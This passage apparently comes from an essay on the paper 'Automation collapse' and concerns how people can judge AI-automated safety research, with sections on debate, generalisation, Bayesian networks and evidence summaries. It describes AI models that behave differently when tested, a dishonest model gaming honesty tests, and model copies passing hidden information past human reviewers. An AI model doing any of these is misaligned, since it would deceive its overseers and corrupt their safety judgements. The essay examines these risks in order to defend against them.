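*Automation collapse* also recommends considering whether a simpler arrangement would work. If a plan depends on an agent's ability to construct situations that expose misbehaviour, a developer might instead train an attacking model to do only that. The attacker would have less freedom than a general research agent, so people could analyse it more easily. The developer might also be able to use a weaker model, which is less likely to be misaligned.

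In the third approach, people read the AI systems' reasoning as well as their results. This avoids the collapse but makes the reviewers' job much harder. For example, an agent might reword a harmless request thousands of times until one version makes a model misbehave. The request would look natural, but a user would almost never write that exact version, so the finding would exaggerate the danger. A reviewer would have to understand how the agent found the request to notice the exaggeration.

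One reader of the essay asked why the third approach doesn't collapse as well, which seems a fair question. Somebody who relies on a reviewer's approval needs a reason to think the reviewer can tell good arguments of this kind from bad ones, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that reviewers can.

### Whether readers would discount AI-made research

One objection in online discussion of the May 2026 paper was that people trust delegated work less than their own. They know that some AI-made research is bad, even when they can't tell which, so it changes their beliefs less. A million AI-written papers might count for no more than a few thousand human ones. On this view, the main danger is that automated research turns out to be much less useful than its volume suggests, and false confidence is a smaller worry.

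Sensible readers do behave this way, but the result depends on how they apply the discount. Suppose a reader trusts each of the ten studies only half as much, so that each pass multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 3. Ten passes still multiply the odds by about 58, which takes even odds to 98%. With hundreds of studies, almost any discount on single papers would be too small. The reader has to discount the whole body of evidence by asking what could make all of it wrong together. A reader who does that will stay close to 83%, and in that case the objection succeeds.

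An engineer who tests physical machines thought the hard part was narrower than the paper suggests. In that field, people list the kinds of situation that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for kinds they have left out. For the delivery van, such a list would probably have included the weather. This method can turn part of a vague judgement about safety into something people can count. The engineer accepted that the method doesn't help with correlated evidence, or with a system that behaves differently because someone is testing it, as a scheming AI would.

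Others thought the paper was too optimistic because it doesn't examine whether researchers are asking the right question. In the 1980s and 1990s, airliners flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Engineers had checked the automation against its specification, but it took researchers from another field to point out that pilots could lose track of what the automation was doing. Better ways of combining the engineers' evidence would not have revealed this. The example supports Longino's argument for critics with different assumptions, and it is a reason to worry about letting agents that all have the same training choose the questions.

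Another objection was that the paper considers only a modest use of AI, in which agents test the next model. Highly capable agents might instead build a complete theory of how minds work and derive safe designs from it. That might avoid the need to combine thousands of test results, but people would still have to decide whether the theory was true of real systems. If they couldn't follow the theory, the fifth reason given earlier would apply.

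### Training agents to make better judgements

If human approval is an unreliable guide, developers need another way to train agents on these tasks. They could train agents on something easier to check and rely on the skill generalising, or carrying over, to the task that matters. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. People can't reliably grade such designs, but they can train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those results are known. To predict well, the agent may have to learn what drives a model's behaviour.

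The agent learns only about behaviour in the honesty tests, so the training task is limited by the quality of those tests. If a dishonest model can recognise the tests and behave well in them, an agent that predicts every result perfectly may have learned nothing about what the model does elsewhere.

Some people expect that training on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will produce good judgement in general. They can point out that models already write well, even though writing is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can recognise good writing, so developers could train for it directly. Models' success at writing is therefore little evidence about how they will do on tasks where people's approval is a poor guide to quality.

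Researchers could find out whether a skill carries over by developing a theory of generalisation good enough to predict it, or by finding a way to grade the difficult task itself. Scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided, aims to do the second. A developer might then train an agent on the easier task and use the oversight method, which takes more resources, only to confirm that the training had worked.

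Most such methods split a hard judgement into easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge. If the claim rests on a chain of deductions, one false link defeats it. The opponent points to that link, and the judge only has to rule on it, however long the argument is.

Debate has at least three weaknesses as a way of judging safety assessments:

- Some of the smaller questions are still matters of judgement. A judge may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is to a much larger one, and experts may disagree. Splitting the task helps only if the smaller questions are easier than the original, and Bowkis and colleagues regard that as an open question for safety research.
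- An assessment usually isn't a chain of deductions. In the example of the ten studies, no link is false. The opponent could point to the shared assumption, but the judge would then have to decide whether the chance that it fails is 2% or 20%, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the answer.
- An AI system might know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to show a person where it is. *Automation collapse* lists this among the known worries about scalable oversight, along with the possibility that people make consistent errors which agents learn to exploit.

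Carlsmith, who is more hopeful about these methods, also doubts that splitting a task always works. A large team of untrained people would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone split it into small questions and they could hear AI systems debate the answers. Simpler aids, such as better-trained judges or rounds of structured discussion among experts, may improve human judgement, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that judgement to remain too limited.

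They suggest testing all these methods on problems with known answers. Some problems could come from work that experts can judge but other people can't. Researchers could give non-experts a form of AI assistance and measure how close they come to the experts' verdicts. Other problems could come from research completed after a model's training data ends. In a third proposal, one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team, with its own AI help, tries to find them. These experiments would show how often the methods catch errors in the kind of work that safety decisions depend on. They would still reveal little about errors that experts themselves overlook, because the experts' verdicts would be treated as the correct answers.

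### Combining evidence that isn't independent

Engineers already have a tool for the second failure, called a Bayesian network. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and the arrows show which statements depend on which, with probabilities attached. A network for the ten studies would have one node for the shared assumption and one for whether the model is safe, each with arrows to all ten results, and it would give the correct factor of 5. Bowkis and colleagues mention a proposal to use such networks in safety cases.

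A network can only contain the dependencies that somebody thought of, and its probabilities are often judgements too. The number of probabilities also grows quickly as dependencies are added. A yes-or-no statement that depends on ten others can need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of their answers.

Before 2008, analysts who priced bundles of mortgages estimated the correlation between defaults using data from a period in which house prices had only risen. When prices fell across the country, borrowers defaulted together far more often than the analysts' models predicted. An AI developer could make the same mistake by using data from models that can't yet scheme to estimate how safety studies depend on one another.

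Software could at least record the visible connections between studies. One researcher has tried building an interface that shows which studies share a dataset or an assumption and lets people rerun each study with one click. If a dataset turned out to be faulty, users could see every result that depended on it. The researcher has not yet found a version useful enough to adopt in their own work.

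Another approach is to reduce the amount of evidence. A developer could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, but people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose instead that an agent periodically produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score, which developers could train agents to raise. Reviewers could then keep up with the field by examining a few studies thoroughly.

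The score measures how faithfully the new studies represent the old ones, so studies that preserve a shared mistake would also score well. If all the original papers assumed that the model couldn't recognise a test, a perfect summary would lead the second agent to the same overconfident conclusions. Two copies of one model might also pass information through details that mean nothing to a human reader, which would raise the score without helping the reviewers. The main benefit would be to give people time to examine the assumption, which they could easily overlook among thousands of papers.
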